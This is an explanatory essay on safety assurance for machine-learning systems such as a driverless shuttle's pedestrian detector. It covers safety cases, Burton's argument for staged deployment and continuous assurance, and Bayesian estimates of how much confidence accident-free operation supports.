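# Building up confidence in AI safety step by step, and regulating in stages

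## What safety assurance is and what "incremental" can mean

Safety assurance is the work of giving good reasons to believe that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard is "safe enough" because hardly any useful machine is absolutely safe. Safety assurance was developed for machines whose failures can kill people, such as aircraft, trains and nuclear plants, and engineers now want to extend it to AI systems. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and engineers can partly measure it. Whether a risk is acceptable is a social judgment that depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return.

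Safety assurance provides the grounds for knowing that a system is safe. A system can be safe even when nobody has those grounds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, count a system as assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely. They want "rarely" to be given a number, such as no more than once in a million demands.

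### The safety case

Engineers set out these reasons in a safety case, also called an assurance case. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, an argument that connects the two, and the argument's assumptions. The claim is always about a particular use in a particular setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard that refers to a system as "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment".

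An invented example is a small driverless shuttle that carries visitors along three streets of a business park. A camera films the road ahead, and a pedestrian detector, a program trained on labeled images, marks the people in each picture so that the shuttle can brake. The top claim might be that the shuttle injures a pedestrian less than once in ten million kilometers on its approved route. The argument breaks this into smaller claims that someone can check: the detector finds people early enough, the brakes stop the shuttle in the distance that remains, and an attendant on board can step in when the detector fails. The evidence consists of test results, brake trials and records of the attendants' drills. Its assumptions include that the shuttle never exceeds 20 kilometers an hour, that it runs only in daylight, and that staff clean the lens every morning. If staff stop cleaning the lens,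 the top claim no longer follows from the test results, even though the results haven't changed.

Some of these assumptions are also operating limits, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which the shuttle is approved. For automated vehicles, these limits are called the operational design domain. Even within them, the shuttle will sometimes brake too late. The risk that remains once all the safety measures are in place is called residual risk, and the case has to show that it is small enough to accept.

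Another kind of doubt concerns the safety case rather than the shuttle. If tests show that the detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand, but the test images contained hardly any children, that figure may be wrong. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) calls this assurance uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about whether the argument is complete and valid. More evidence can reduce it without making the shuttle any safer.

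Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil industry and the railways followed after disasters of their own. The regulator set a goal and the operator had to show how it would meet it, an approach that suits technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Habli and colleagues favor safety cases but acknowledge their weaknesses. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, and critics have pointed out that there is little robust evidence for safety cases as a way of regulating. Industries adopted them largely because they look sensible. A written case does at least let critics examine the reasoning.

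### How engineers assure conventional software

The shuttle's doors also have a controller, an ordinary program written line by line. To assure a program like this, engineers first identify hazards, the circumstances that carry an unacceptable risk of harm. One common method is to ask what might happen if each of the system's outputs is late, wrong, or absent. Designers then remove each hazard if they can and mitigate it otherwise. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of fire, designers who cannot remove the fuel and the sources of ignition add a system to put fires out, and must then analyze what happens when that system fails.

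After some rounds of this, the engineers have requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world. From these they derive specifications, which state how the system's parts will do so, and then they write the code. They try to confine the critical functions to a few small, simple parts, because those parts will need the closest scrutiny.

For the doors, the hazard is a passenger falling out of a moving shuttle. The requirement is that the doors stay locked while the shuttle moves, and the specification might be that the controller holds the lock whenever the wheel sensor reads above zero. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three checks on a chain like this one:

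- **Intent:** the specification must deliver the requirement. Here it does not. On ice the wheels can stop turning while the shuttle slides, and the doors will unlock.
- **Correctness:** the code must match the specification.
- **Innocuity:** code that no requirement called for, such as the unused part of a software library, must do no harm.

They take this scheme from a proposal for certifying civil aircraft in the United States, though little in it is specific to aircraft. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly describe the common principles underlying different industries' standards as "constant across domains and across projects".

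Tests support every step of a safety case, but they are not enough on their own. For airliners, the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours, which no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate. Most of the confidence comes from the engineers knowing why each part is there and being able to explain why it works. Independent assessors then check the case for gaps before the system is released.

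### Why machine learning breaks the pattern

Nobody can do for the pedestrian detector what the engineers did for the doors, because no line of its code describes a pedestrian. The developers ran many labeled images through a network and adjusted its internal numbers until its outputs matched the labels. The resulting rule is spread across those numbers in a form that nobody can simply read. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can currently understand such components in the way conventional assurance requires.

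Engineers can follow the chain from hazard to program part of the way. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does this for a stop-sign detector in a self-driving car, where the hazard is that the car fails to stop. The detector must therefore find any stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of video frames once the sign is within 80 meters. It must also keep false detections below 1 percent per frame and the error in the sign's position within 1.2 meters. The paper then translates these requirements into mean average precision, a score machine-learning engineers use that reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it places them. The score must reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

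The steps so far would be familiar to a conventional safety engineer. But at the next step down, the stop-sign detector has a collection of images instead of the detailed specification that the door controller had, and the developers must argue that this collection is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A requirement's meaning can also change as it is translated into more detailed requirements. If a tester pools the frames from many signs, a detector could miss every frame of one sign in twenty and still pass at 95 percent.

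*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the term "specification insufficiency" for requirements that fail to capture safe behavior in every reasonably foreseeable situation. For example, it may be unclear whether a child in a dinosaur costume or a worker halfway out of a manhole counts as a pedestrian. People settle such cases without thinking but could never write them all down. One remedy in the paper is to require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. This makes the specification cleaner, but a shuttle that follows it would probably also brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

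A performance insufficiency is a weakness in the trained model, and it can exist even when the requirement is clear. The detector may fail on scenes unlike its training images, or give different results for two images that a person could barely tell apart.

Both sorts of insufficiency can lie dormant in a system with no broken parts until a triggering condition exposes them, such as low sun behind someone crossing the road. Developers can discover some triggering conditions in advance and design around them or exclude them through the operating limits. Others are rare, or arise from unusual combinations of circumstances, and become known only in use. Burton and McDermid expect some unknown triggering conditions to remain in any complex system of this kind. They add that ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard from which the term comes, offers no guidance on how to set a numerical criterion for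 when few enough remain.

The openness of the environment also undermines the arithmetic. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* puts the condition for acceptable safety in a form that amounts to this:

P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

Here *i* is an input, such as a camera picture, and M(i) is the model's output for it. A(i) means that the input falls within the assumptions, G means that the output meets the safety requirement, and AC is the acceptance criterion. The probability on the left depends on how often each kind of input occurs in real use, which nobody knows exactly for a public street.

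Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 10 percent at dusk. If 5 percent of the test pictures show dusk, the measured miss rate is 1.45 percent. On a route where 30 percent of encounters happen at dusk, the same detector misses 3.7 percent. If the operator runs the shuttle only in full daylight, the miss rate falls to 1 percent for as long as somebody enforces that limit. In assurance, operating limits mainly serve to narrow a claim until the available evidence can support it.

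Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to base the safety case on simpler systems that surround the learned component and check its behavior, rather than on the component itself. Some of these guards, such as a speed limiter, are conventional enough to assure with traditional methods. But a guard against missed pedestrians has to detect pedestrians itself, which they acknowledge usually requires more machine learning.

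### Approval before use and supervision during use

Approval before use is a decision that a system may enter service, based on the evidence available at the time. Supervision during use starts afterwards and lasts as long as the system runs. Airliners get both. A regulator certifies the design before any aircraft built to it carries passengers. After that, operators must report incidents, investigators examine them, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can order corrections or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX from 2019 to 2020.

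For automated driving, Burton and McDermid describe a proposal from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, that would separate responsibility for approving vehicles from responsibility for monitoring their safety in use. A manufacturer would submit a safety case to the approving authority, and an in-use regulator would later compare accident rates on the road with a target. If one manufacturer's vehicles did worse than the target, the regulator might work with that manufacturer on improvements. If every manufacturer's vehicles did equally badly, the regulator might conclude that the technical rules were at fault and seek to change them. The advantage is that the approving authority does not have to quantify residual risk before there is any experience of it, but the public bears that risk while the in-use regulator measures it.

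Supervising a system does not make its introduction incremental. For example, an airline can use a newly certified airliner for everything its certificate allows from the first day, under full supervision.

### Three meanings of "incremental"

"Incremental" can describe people's confidence in a system, the deployment of the system, or the law that governs it. People confuse these because they often change together, but each can change without the others.

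Suppose that the shuttle runs for two years on the same three streets under the same permit. The operator logs every instance of hard braking, engineers compare the people on the route with the people in the test images, and the safety case gets stronger. Confidence has grown with the evidence, while the deployment and the law are where they were. (Confidence can also fall. A single near miss in conditions that nobody had thought of may knock out an assumption.)

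Suppose instead that the owner signs a contract with the neighboring town. The shuttle moves to ten streets, then to thirty, then to an evening service, and nobody looks at the records from the business park. Deployment has widened in stages without building confidence that the shuttle is safe. If anything, confidence should have dropped, because daylight runs in a quiet park are weak evidence of how safe the shuttle will be on a high street at night.

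In a third version, a legislature passes an act requiring operators of driverless shuttles to register this year, report accidents from next year, and submit a safety case from the year after. This is a phase-in, because the duties take effect on fixed dates regardless of how much the shuttles have operated. Graduated obligations instead grow with a system's risk, capability or scale of use. For example, a rule that an operator with more than a hundred shuttles must pay for an outside audit could apply in full from the day the act passes.

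Arguments about one meaning of "incremental" do not carry over to the others. For example, if a law's duties take effect too late, that is no reason against starting the shuttle on three streets, and a gradual rollout does not by itself show that anyone learned from it.

Regulators can, however, tie confidence and deployment together on purpose. Under staged approval, an authority permits one stage at a time, each a period of use under fixed limits. When a stage ends, the authority uses the evidence from it to decide whether to widen, keep or narrow the limits, or withdraw the system. This arrangement is most appealing when nobody can complete the safety case before release. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, hold that some assurance uncertainty will always remain for autonomous systems built on AI.

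## Burton's argument that confidence has to grow in stages

Simon Burton worked on safety at the car-parts maker Bosch before he became a professor of systems safety at the University of York. While still at Bosch, he wrote a University of York blog post, *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), arguing that "a perfect assurance argument will never be possible during design time" and that engineers would therefore have to keep checking a system's performance in the field.

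He has since developed this thought with several co-authors. He wrote the white paper *Closing the gaps* with John McDermid, a colleague at York, and *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* with Benjamin Herd of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. The most recent text is the 2025 paper with Jie Zou and Sepeedeh Shahbeigi Roudposhti. Pieced together from these texts, the argument runs roughly as follows:

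1. AI systems that work in open surroundings, such as public streets, are complex, and so are the surroundings and the tasks.
2. Because of this complexity, nobody knows enough about the surroundings, the task and the system to predict everything the system will do.
3. So nobody can write a safety case before use that is complete and certain to stay valid.
4. Restricting where and how the system runs reduces what people need to know, sometimes by enough to allow a convincing safety case for the restricted use.
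5. Restricted use yields evidence that developers could not have gathered beforehand.
6. If this evidence strengthens the safety case, the operator can lift some of the restrictions. If it weakens the case, the operator has to tighten them or withdraw the system.

Confidence and the scope of use should therefore grow together for as long as the system runs. The steps from restriction onward come mainly from Burton's paper with Herd. His white paper with McDermid extends them to regulators.

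### Why the safety case stays incomplete

Burton and his co-authors call a system complex only if some of its behavior emerges from interactions between its parts and nobody could predict that behavior from knowing the parts and their interactions. For example, the shuttle in the business park might brake exactly as designed, but cyclists might learn that it always gives way and start cutting in front of it.

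Complexity creates what the authors call a semantic gap, the difference between what people want from a system and what they have managed to specify. The unclear case of the child in a dinosaur costume is an example. In an interview with Hans-Thomas Hengl, *I've always had a great affinity for research*, Burton says his first reason for concern is that engineers use machine learning where they cannot specify the function in detail. A conventional safety case therefore tends to be hardest to write for the jobs where machine learning is most useful.

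Burton and Herd sort the resulting ignorance into levels, following the economist Sheila Dow. Suppose that the shuttle's detector finds 9,900 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a set of test images:

- **Chance:** nobody can say whether it will find the next one, even if its true success rate is known exactly.
- **Statistical confidence:** the true rate on images of this kind probably lies between 98.8 and 99.2 percent.
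- **Completeness of the evidence:** the images may leave out people whom the shuttle will meet, in which case 99 percent is the wrong figure for this route.
- **Knowledge of the structure:** engineers may not know which features of a street affect the detector, so they cannot even say what kinds of image are missing.

Another 10,000 images from the same source would narrow the statistical range but would not reduce the last two doubts. Burton and Herd consider a safety case strong only if the uncertainty is mild at every level. At the last level, people often have only qualitative judgment to rely on.

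Testing involves a second substitution, because developers cannot always measure directly whether the detector meets its safety requirement. They instead measure properties that they expect to go along with it, such as whether the detector's answers stay stable when an image changes slightly. They work out λ, the share of test samples that fail the check, and treat the detector as safe enough if 1 − λ reaches the acceptance criterion. This inference holds only if the samples represent real street conditions and the measured property is a good proxy for safety. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between λ and the real failure rate the "assurance gap". In experiments for *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) found that common performance scores given as single numbers tend to overestimate how well a model performs.

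Even a complete safety case would not stay complete, because streets change, developers update the software, and people revise their views about which risks they will accept. Burton and McDermid conclude that historical data are an unreliable guide to future risk. Someone therefore has to keep the evidence up to date even if the shuttle never leaves its three streets.

Burton's argument holds only if the safety cases for some AI systems are missing too much to accept. Some incompleteness is not enough, because every safety case for a complicated machine is incomplete to some extent, including an airliner's, and nobody infers that airlines should introduce airliners one route at a time. Whether too much is missing depends on the system. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* treats the complexity of the task, the data and the model each as a continuum. Burton and McDermid expect far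 less uncertainty from a function that reads traffic signs and warns about the speed limit than from one that recognizes pedestrians in a city. Burton and Herd also describe an earlier project in which engineers produced a convincing and comprehensive safety case for a learned component. The function was simple, and the engineers chose a kind of model whose relevant properties they could determine with high certainty. A good safety case before use is therefore possible for some learned components, and some may not need staged release.

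### The inner and outer loops

Burton and Herd ask whether anyone can realistically make a convincing safety case for products that rely on machine learning, such as automated cars, mobile robots and medical devices. They answer that developers should acknowledge what they do not know and compensate by restricting the conditions of use. They turn this into a process with two loops.

The inner loop takes place during development. Engineers derive safety requirements for the model from the requirements on the whole system, then repeatedly collect data, train the model, evaluate it and improve it. Burton and Herd add a safety analysis to this familiar cycle to find the causes of dangerous errors. If the detector often misses people who step out from behind parked vans, engineers might trace this to training images in which nearly everyone is visible from head to foot. The developers then add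 images of half-hidden people and a requirement that covers them. If the detector still falls short, they tell the engineers responsible for the whole shuttle, who can demand less of the detector and compensate elsewhere, perhaps with a radar or a lower speed beside parked vehicles.

Once there is enough evidence for a safety case, reviewers examine the case. They check whether its assumptions about the setting are right, whether the evidence is trustworthy and relevant, and whether the conclusions follow. If they find a weakness, the developers may have to return to the inner loop. The model enters service only after the reviewers confirm their confidence in the case.

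The outer loop starts from what people learn while the system is running. Observations can reduce uncertainty, for example when a year of records confirms that the mix of pedestrians on the route matches the mix in the test images. This can justify looser limits, but only after the developers repeat the assurance process for the wider use. Observations can also increase uncertainty, by revealing a new triggering condition or contradicting an assumption. The operator may then have to restrict the system or take it out of service until someone can make a convincing case that accounts for the new knowledge.

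Narrowing a service should be faster than widening it. An operator can ban evening runs the same day because of one alarming record, but needs a new safety case before adding them. This asymmetry is a large part of what keeps people safe, but commercial pressure works against it because operators make more money from a wider service than from a narrower one.

In his 2018 post, Burton suggested that besides changing the operating limits from stage to stage, engineers could place heavier safety requirements on the learned function itself as the evidence for it improved. The shuttle might start with a radar that can trigger the brakes on its own, so that little depends on the camera. Later the engineers could rely more on the camera without changing the route.

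Parts of the outer loop resemble a practice in ordinary software engineering, where teams release a product, monitor it and update it continuously. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (2025) reviews research on this practice in automated driving and describes it as a way to expand operating limits and keep a system safe when anomalies appear. The review adds that safety specialists want to build some of it into standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. Burton led the ISO/PAS 8800 project, according to the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024).

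Practice has not caught up. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues find that current methods for challenging a safety case during operation do not integrate data from the field, which the outer loop depends on. As late as April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described in-use safety assessment of such systems as "conceptual, not yet operational". Companies collect data from their vehicles, but there is mostly no established procedure for using it to update the safety case and then decide on limits.

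### Where the argument stops

Burton and Herd offer staged use as a remedy for only some systems. They think that a sustained assurance effort may eventually produce enough confidence when the environment and the task are highly uncertain but engineers understand the system well. They are also fairly hopeful about the reverse case, such as an opaque neural network that learns a simple and well-defined task. But when the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they find a convincing safety case "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies".

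An ordinary city street seems to put a pedestrian detector on the wrong side of this boundary, because the network is opaque, the street is open to anyone, and people disagree about what counts as a pedestrian. The shuttle is on the right side because it is restricted to three quiet streets, in daylight, at low speed and with an attendant. Each restriction the operator lifts moves it back toward the boundary, unless people have meanwhile learned enough to reduce the uncertainty by at least as much. The shuttle could quite possibly make steady progress through several stages and never qualify for the high street, because no amount of experience in the park makes the network less opaque or the high street less open.

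It is also hard to tell which systems are within reach of a convincing safety case. Burton and McDermid would like regulators to consider "systematic task complexity", roughly how difficult it is to model everything relevant to a function and its setting. They leave the criteria for judging it to future research, and expect any measure to be relative, comparing a system with ones that engineers already understand. For now, assessors rely on expert judgment to decide.

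The white paper's scope is narrower still. It considers machine learning only for specific tasks within a well-defined context, which the authors also call narrow AI. They leave out artificial general intelligence and end-to-end learning, in which a single network might turn camera pictures directly into steering and braking. Both, they write, would raise "a raft of open issues". They also think that systems able to change their own goals should not be used for safety-related tasks in open surroundings. The authors say these exclusions are what allow them to propose an iterative approach. The reason is easy to see for end-to-end driving, because the inner loop depends on giving the detector its own requirement and letting other parts compensate when it falls short, and a single network has no separate detector to which that requirement could apply.

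In the 2025 paper, Burton and colleagues ask what it would take for autonomous AI-based systems to match the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. They identify extensions to conventional methods that, combined in one framework, "may go some way" toward reducing the gaps in assurance. That leaves open whether the gaps would become small enough. Burton was similarly cautious in the 2024 University of York profile, where he said he saw a path to the "gradual introduction" of AI into systems that demand high integrity.

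### Three layers of monitoring and adaptation

Field evidence is useful only if somebody acts on it. Burton and McDermid assign that responsibility to three layers: the technical system and the people who supervise it, the organizations that manage and operate it, and the regulators. They borrow the design from self-adaptive software, in which one program performs the task while a second monitors it and adjusts it when the risk rises. Each layer needs something to observe, a way to tell a real change from a passing fluctuation, and a model for choosing a response.

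On the technical layer, adjustments happen while the system runs. A monitor may detect that the camera images differ from the training images and slow the shuttle down, or the attendant may press the stop button. Burton and McDermid point out that if engineers could define every condition that calls for an adjustment, they could have built the shuttle to handle those conditions in the first place. A monitor therefore adds protection against surprises only if it relies on a fundamentally different model of the world from that of the system it checks. It can also get in the attendant's way if the two respond to the same danger with conflicting actions.

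In what the paper calls continuous assurance, the operator's management looks for flaws in the safety case. An assumption can fail while the vehicle works perfectly, for example if staff stop cleaning the lens. The case should therefore state the bounds within which each claim holds, how often somebody must review it, and which events trigger an early review. The response to a flaw may be more tests, a change to the vehicle, more frequent maintenance or tighter operating limits. Any technical change then has to go back through the safety case.

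For regulators, Burton and McDermid propose "continuous regulation", which puts the rules and standards themselves under scrutiny. Regulators would check actual risk against predictions, much as the in-use regulator in the British proposal would, and revise the rules where they fall short. To do this well, they would need a model of how the rules produce their effects, so that they could estimate the consequences of a change before making it. Burton and McDermid leave developing such a model to future research, and they don't settle how manufacturers, operators and authorities should divide responsibility.

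An example with electric scooters shows how the layers might work together. When a scooter shoots out of a side street, the shuttle's monitor detects an unfamiliar object and brakes. At the end of the month, the operator's engineers count forty such events, although the safety case is based on the park having no scooters. They close one street to the shuttle and order new tests. The regulator then receives similar reports from four other towns and adds scooters to the scenarios that every manufacturer must test. If the engineers never looked at the records, the monitor would keep braking for scooters, but the error in the safety case would go uncorrected until the monitor failed to detect a scooter.

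### Deploying before the rules are complete

Standards require international consensus, which takes time and limits the scope of each document. Burton and McDermid therefore expect standards to lag behind technology. They regard the lack of suitable standards as a key barrier to using AI systems where safety is at stake. They propose setting rigorous conditions for deployment, requiring continuous assurance, and revising the rules rapidly in light of initial deployments. They accept prohibition as an option where no adequate case for safety exists.

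Part of this follows from the argument about safety cases. If nobody can foresee every triggering condition, the people who write standards cannot either, so some rules will have to draw on experience. But this does not mean that deployment cannot wait. A country could leave the first trials to others and learn from their accidents, or wait for better methods. Technical uncertainty alone does not justify going ahead, because that is a policy judgment that requires weighing the benefits of early deployment, which may include lives saved on the roads, against the harm it might do.

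Britain has gone ahead with its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets up technical approval, authorization to drive and regulation throughout a vehicle's life. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the government was still consulting on the statement of safety principles that the Act requires. Regulations on permits for self-driving passenger services had already gone before Parliament by late April. In the University of Warwick's *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomed them as "a clear legal route" to commercial services. So the government was opening a route to deployment before it had settled the general principles. Whether this is a sensible use of stages depends on how narrow the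 first permits are and whether anyone revises the principles once evidence comes in.

### The circularity objection

A skeptic might say that the scheme is circular. An operator needs good reasons to believe the shuttle is safe before putting it on the street, but the best of those reasons are supposed to come from having it on the street.

Burton and Herd can answer the objection that this is circular, because they permit deployment only once reviewers have confirmed their confidence in the safety case for the restricted use. The claim that the shuttle is safe enough within the first stage's limits has to rest on evidence from before that stage, such as tests, analysis and trials on a closed track. Experience from the first stage then helps support a different claim, that the shuttle is safe enough within the second stage's wider limits, so neither claim is used as evidence for itself.

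This reply is sound, but it puts a heavy burden on the first safety case. Although the chance to learn from the first stage is a reason to run it, it doesn't show that the stage is safe. A developer who cannot make the case for three streets in daylight without records from those streets has no answer to the objection, and should go back to the test track or choose a smaller first step.

Two difficulties remain even when the first case looks good. One is that, by Burton's own premises, the case for L₁ is also incomplete. It will contain assumptions that only use can check, and if one of them is false, the people on those three streets will be the first at risk. Starting with L₁ removes the circularity but leaves a question of fairness, since the people who bear the risk of the first stage may not be the people who gain from the later ones. Tight limits and an attendant reduce that risk but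 cannot eliminate it.

The other difficulty is that experience within L₁ is only partial evidence about L₂, just as the daylight runs are only partial evidence about the evening service. The operator needs fresh evidence for whatever is new in L₂, from tests or closely supervised runs. This is why it matters that Burton and Herd require the assurance process to be repeated before any limits are loosened. An operator who skips the repeat because things have gone well so far is, in effect, running the shuttle in the evening without a safety case.

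### Whether use will supply the missing confidence

Even if people cannot know enough to complete a safety case before use, it does not follow that the case will become good enough with use. That is a separate prediction about what people will learn, and it can be wrong in several ways.

The evidence may show that the shuttle is more dangerous than its tests suggested, in which case it should be withdrawn. Good evidence may also arrive too slowly, because the most serious failures are rare. And it can go out of date as fast as the operator collects it. If the developers replace the detector every three months and each new version behaves somewhat differently, two years of records may be of little use for judging the version now on the road.

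Some failures also leave no trace in the records. When the detector misses a pedestrian who happens to step back in time, the shuttle does not brake, and its log records no pedestrian. Burton and McDermid note that the operator gets some observations of the surroundings only through the technical system itself. An operator who relies on them may grow more confident because the shuttle does not detect its own mistakes. The remedy is an independent source of information, such as a roadside camera, the attendant's notes or reports from the public. Burton and McDermid also think monitoring is unlikely to detect safe and useful behavior that the designers ruled out because they could not assure it, so an unnecessary restriction can stay in place indefinitely.

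Burton and Herd conclude only that continued assurance "may eventually lead to a sufficient level of confidence", so a regime built on their argument has to treat permanent restriction and withdrawal as normal results. If every stage ends in a wider permit whatever the records contain, the stages are only a timetable. The premises about complexity and uncertainty would support a ban just as well as a gradual introduction. The case for gradual introduction also depends on the belief that restricted use will be safe enough and will teach people something, and that belief needs separate support for each system.

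Another problem is how to convert confidence, which comes in degrees, into a decision to widen or not. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers often state their main claim as a plain yes or no, for example that deployment "does not pose unacceptable risk", when the evidence often does not support such a definite claim. Tools for tracking confidence during use do not yet help much. According to *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating how well learned components perform in particular situations, monitoring typically reports whether a system has violated a constraint, without quantifying confidence in its probability of failure. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) addresses part of this problem by working out how evidence from operation should raise or lower confidence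 in a safety case.

Burton and McDermid acknowledge the most damaging gap themselves. Continuous assurance works best with leading indicators, which are measurements that signal rising risk before harm occurs. They suggest a few candidates, such as how often human operators have to intervene, but say that leading indicators need more research. In many cases, they say, people may only find the right ones by analyzing a system's behavior afterwards. They add that a complex system can pass a tipping point and change its behavior too quickly for simple monitoring to catch.

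Without leading indicators, the operator learns mainly from accidents and near misses. The outer loop can still tighten the limits, but perhaps only after someone is hurt. This also weakens the first safety case, because one of the claims Burton and Herd include in it is that the operator will detect and deal with problems that emerge in use. An operator with no tested way of doing so cannot count that claim as evidence of safety. The limits of each stage would then have to be narrow enough for the shuttle to be acceptably safe even if the first warning of a problem is an accident.

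## Calculating how much confidence each stage can add

If a stage goes well, it has no accidents. It is hard to judge how much confidence this should add, because zero accidents in 50,000 kilometers does not mean that the accident rate is zero. An operator can use the record to estimate which accident rates are implausible and how likely the next stage is to go as well as the last. Both estimates tend to support less confidence than people expect, unless there were strong reasons to trust the system before the stage began.

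### What an accident-free record proves

Suppose that the shuttle has the same small chance λ of an accident in every kilometer, and that one kilometer has no influence on the next. Its probability of covering n kilometers without an accident is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−λn) when λ is small. Now suppose that the regulator wants less than one accident per D kilometers. A shuttle that only just fails this target has λ = 1/D, so it would complete n kilometers without an accident with probability e^(−n/D). To push the chance of such a lucky pass down to 5 percent, the test has to last for

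n = D × ln 20 ≈ 3D

kilometers. For a target of one collision per 3.85 million kilometers, that comes to about 11.5 million accident-free kilometers.

The claim in the shuttle's safety case, less than one injured pedestrian per ten million kilometers, would take 30 million accident-free kilometers to demonstrate. A shuttle that averages 10 kilometers an hour for eight hours a day covers about 29,000 kilometers a year, so one shuttle would need roughly a thousand years and a hundred shuttles would need ten. If an accident happens, the required distance rises to about 47 million kilometers, and after a second accident to about 63 million.

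The 95 percent figure means that a shuttle that misses the target has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. People often misread it as the probability that the shuttle meets its target. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is a judgment of how plausible each accident rate was before the test. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the test results to give an updated estimate.

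*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) revisits a well-known RAND Corporation study that applied the classical calculation to deaths on American roads. Human drivers were involved in about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that they match that rate, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles at the time.

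For aircraft software, testing to the required reliability would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so engineers running one copy until it failed would wait 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

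Even if developers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement, reaching a strict reliability target can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell as programmers removed its bugs. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

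### What a safe stage says about the next one

These calculations concern the accident rate. An authority deciding on a permit can ask the more modest question of whether the next year of operation is likely to pass without an accident. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, regard this as the real question in most deployment decisions, and the accident rate as a mathematical detail used to answer it.

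Take an assessor who has no idea how dangerous the shuttle is and treats every accident rate as equally plausible, which is called a flat prior. After n accident-free kilometers, Bayes' theorem weights each rate λ by e^(−λn), the chance that a shuttle with that rate would have produced the clean record. The probability of another m accident-free kilometers is then

∫ e^(−λ(n+m)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λn) dλ = n / (n + m)

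If the next stage is as long as everything before it, m equals n and the probability is one half. After 10,000 safe kilometers, for example, the assessor should put the chance of another 10,000 without an accident at only 50%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same formula for hours of running time. They point out that someone with no other grounds for belief would need a billion failure-free hours to conclude that the software had an even chance of lasting another billion. They concede that it is debatable whether a flat prior correctly represents ignorance, but add that no other way of representing it would close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

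After n safe kilometers, this assessor can permit only n/19 more if the next stage is to have a 95 percent chance of being accident-free. After 10,000 safe kilometers, that is 526 more. If each stage adds 1/19 of the total so far, doubling the total takes 14 stages.

Splitting a stage into smaller steps also doesn't make an accident less likely. If the total grows from n₀ to n₁ and then to n₂, the chance that both steps pass safely is (n₀/n₁) × (n₁/n₂) = n₀/n₂, the same as for a single large step. An operator who doubles the total therefore faces a 50% chance of an accident, whether in 14 steps or one. Small steps help only because they let people stop along the way. If the engineers find something worrying after the third step, they can cancel the other eleven, and if an accident happens, the fleet is still small.

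### How a good reason for trust allows larger steps

Engineers usually have some evidence that a vehicle is safe before it goes on the road. The shuttle, for example, has brakes they understand and a speed limiter they can check line by line. Suppose this evidence supports a probability P that the self-driving functions will practically never cause an accident. With probability 1 − P, they have some defect that will cause accidents at an unknown rate.

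Conservative Bayesian inference handles this by asking the assessor only for P and then assuming the worst about everything else. If the defective shuttle has accident rate λ, its chance of driving n kilometers safely is x = e^(−λn), and its chance of driving 2n kilometers safely is x². After n safe kilometers, the probability that the next n are also safe is therefore

(P + (1 − P)x²) / (P + (1 − P)x)

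A very dangerous shuttle would probably have had its accident already, and one that is only slightly dangerous will probably get through the next stage as well. The worst case lies between them. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives x = √P / (1 + √P), and putting this back into the formula gives a worst-case probability of

2√P / (1 + √P)

The next n kilometers have at least a 97.4 percent chance of being free of accidents if P is 90 percent, and at least an 82.8 percent chance if P is 50 percent. The record is the same in both cases, and the same as for the ignorant assessor who had to settle for 50 percent. The results differ because of what people could justify before the shuttle moved.

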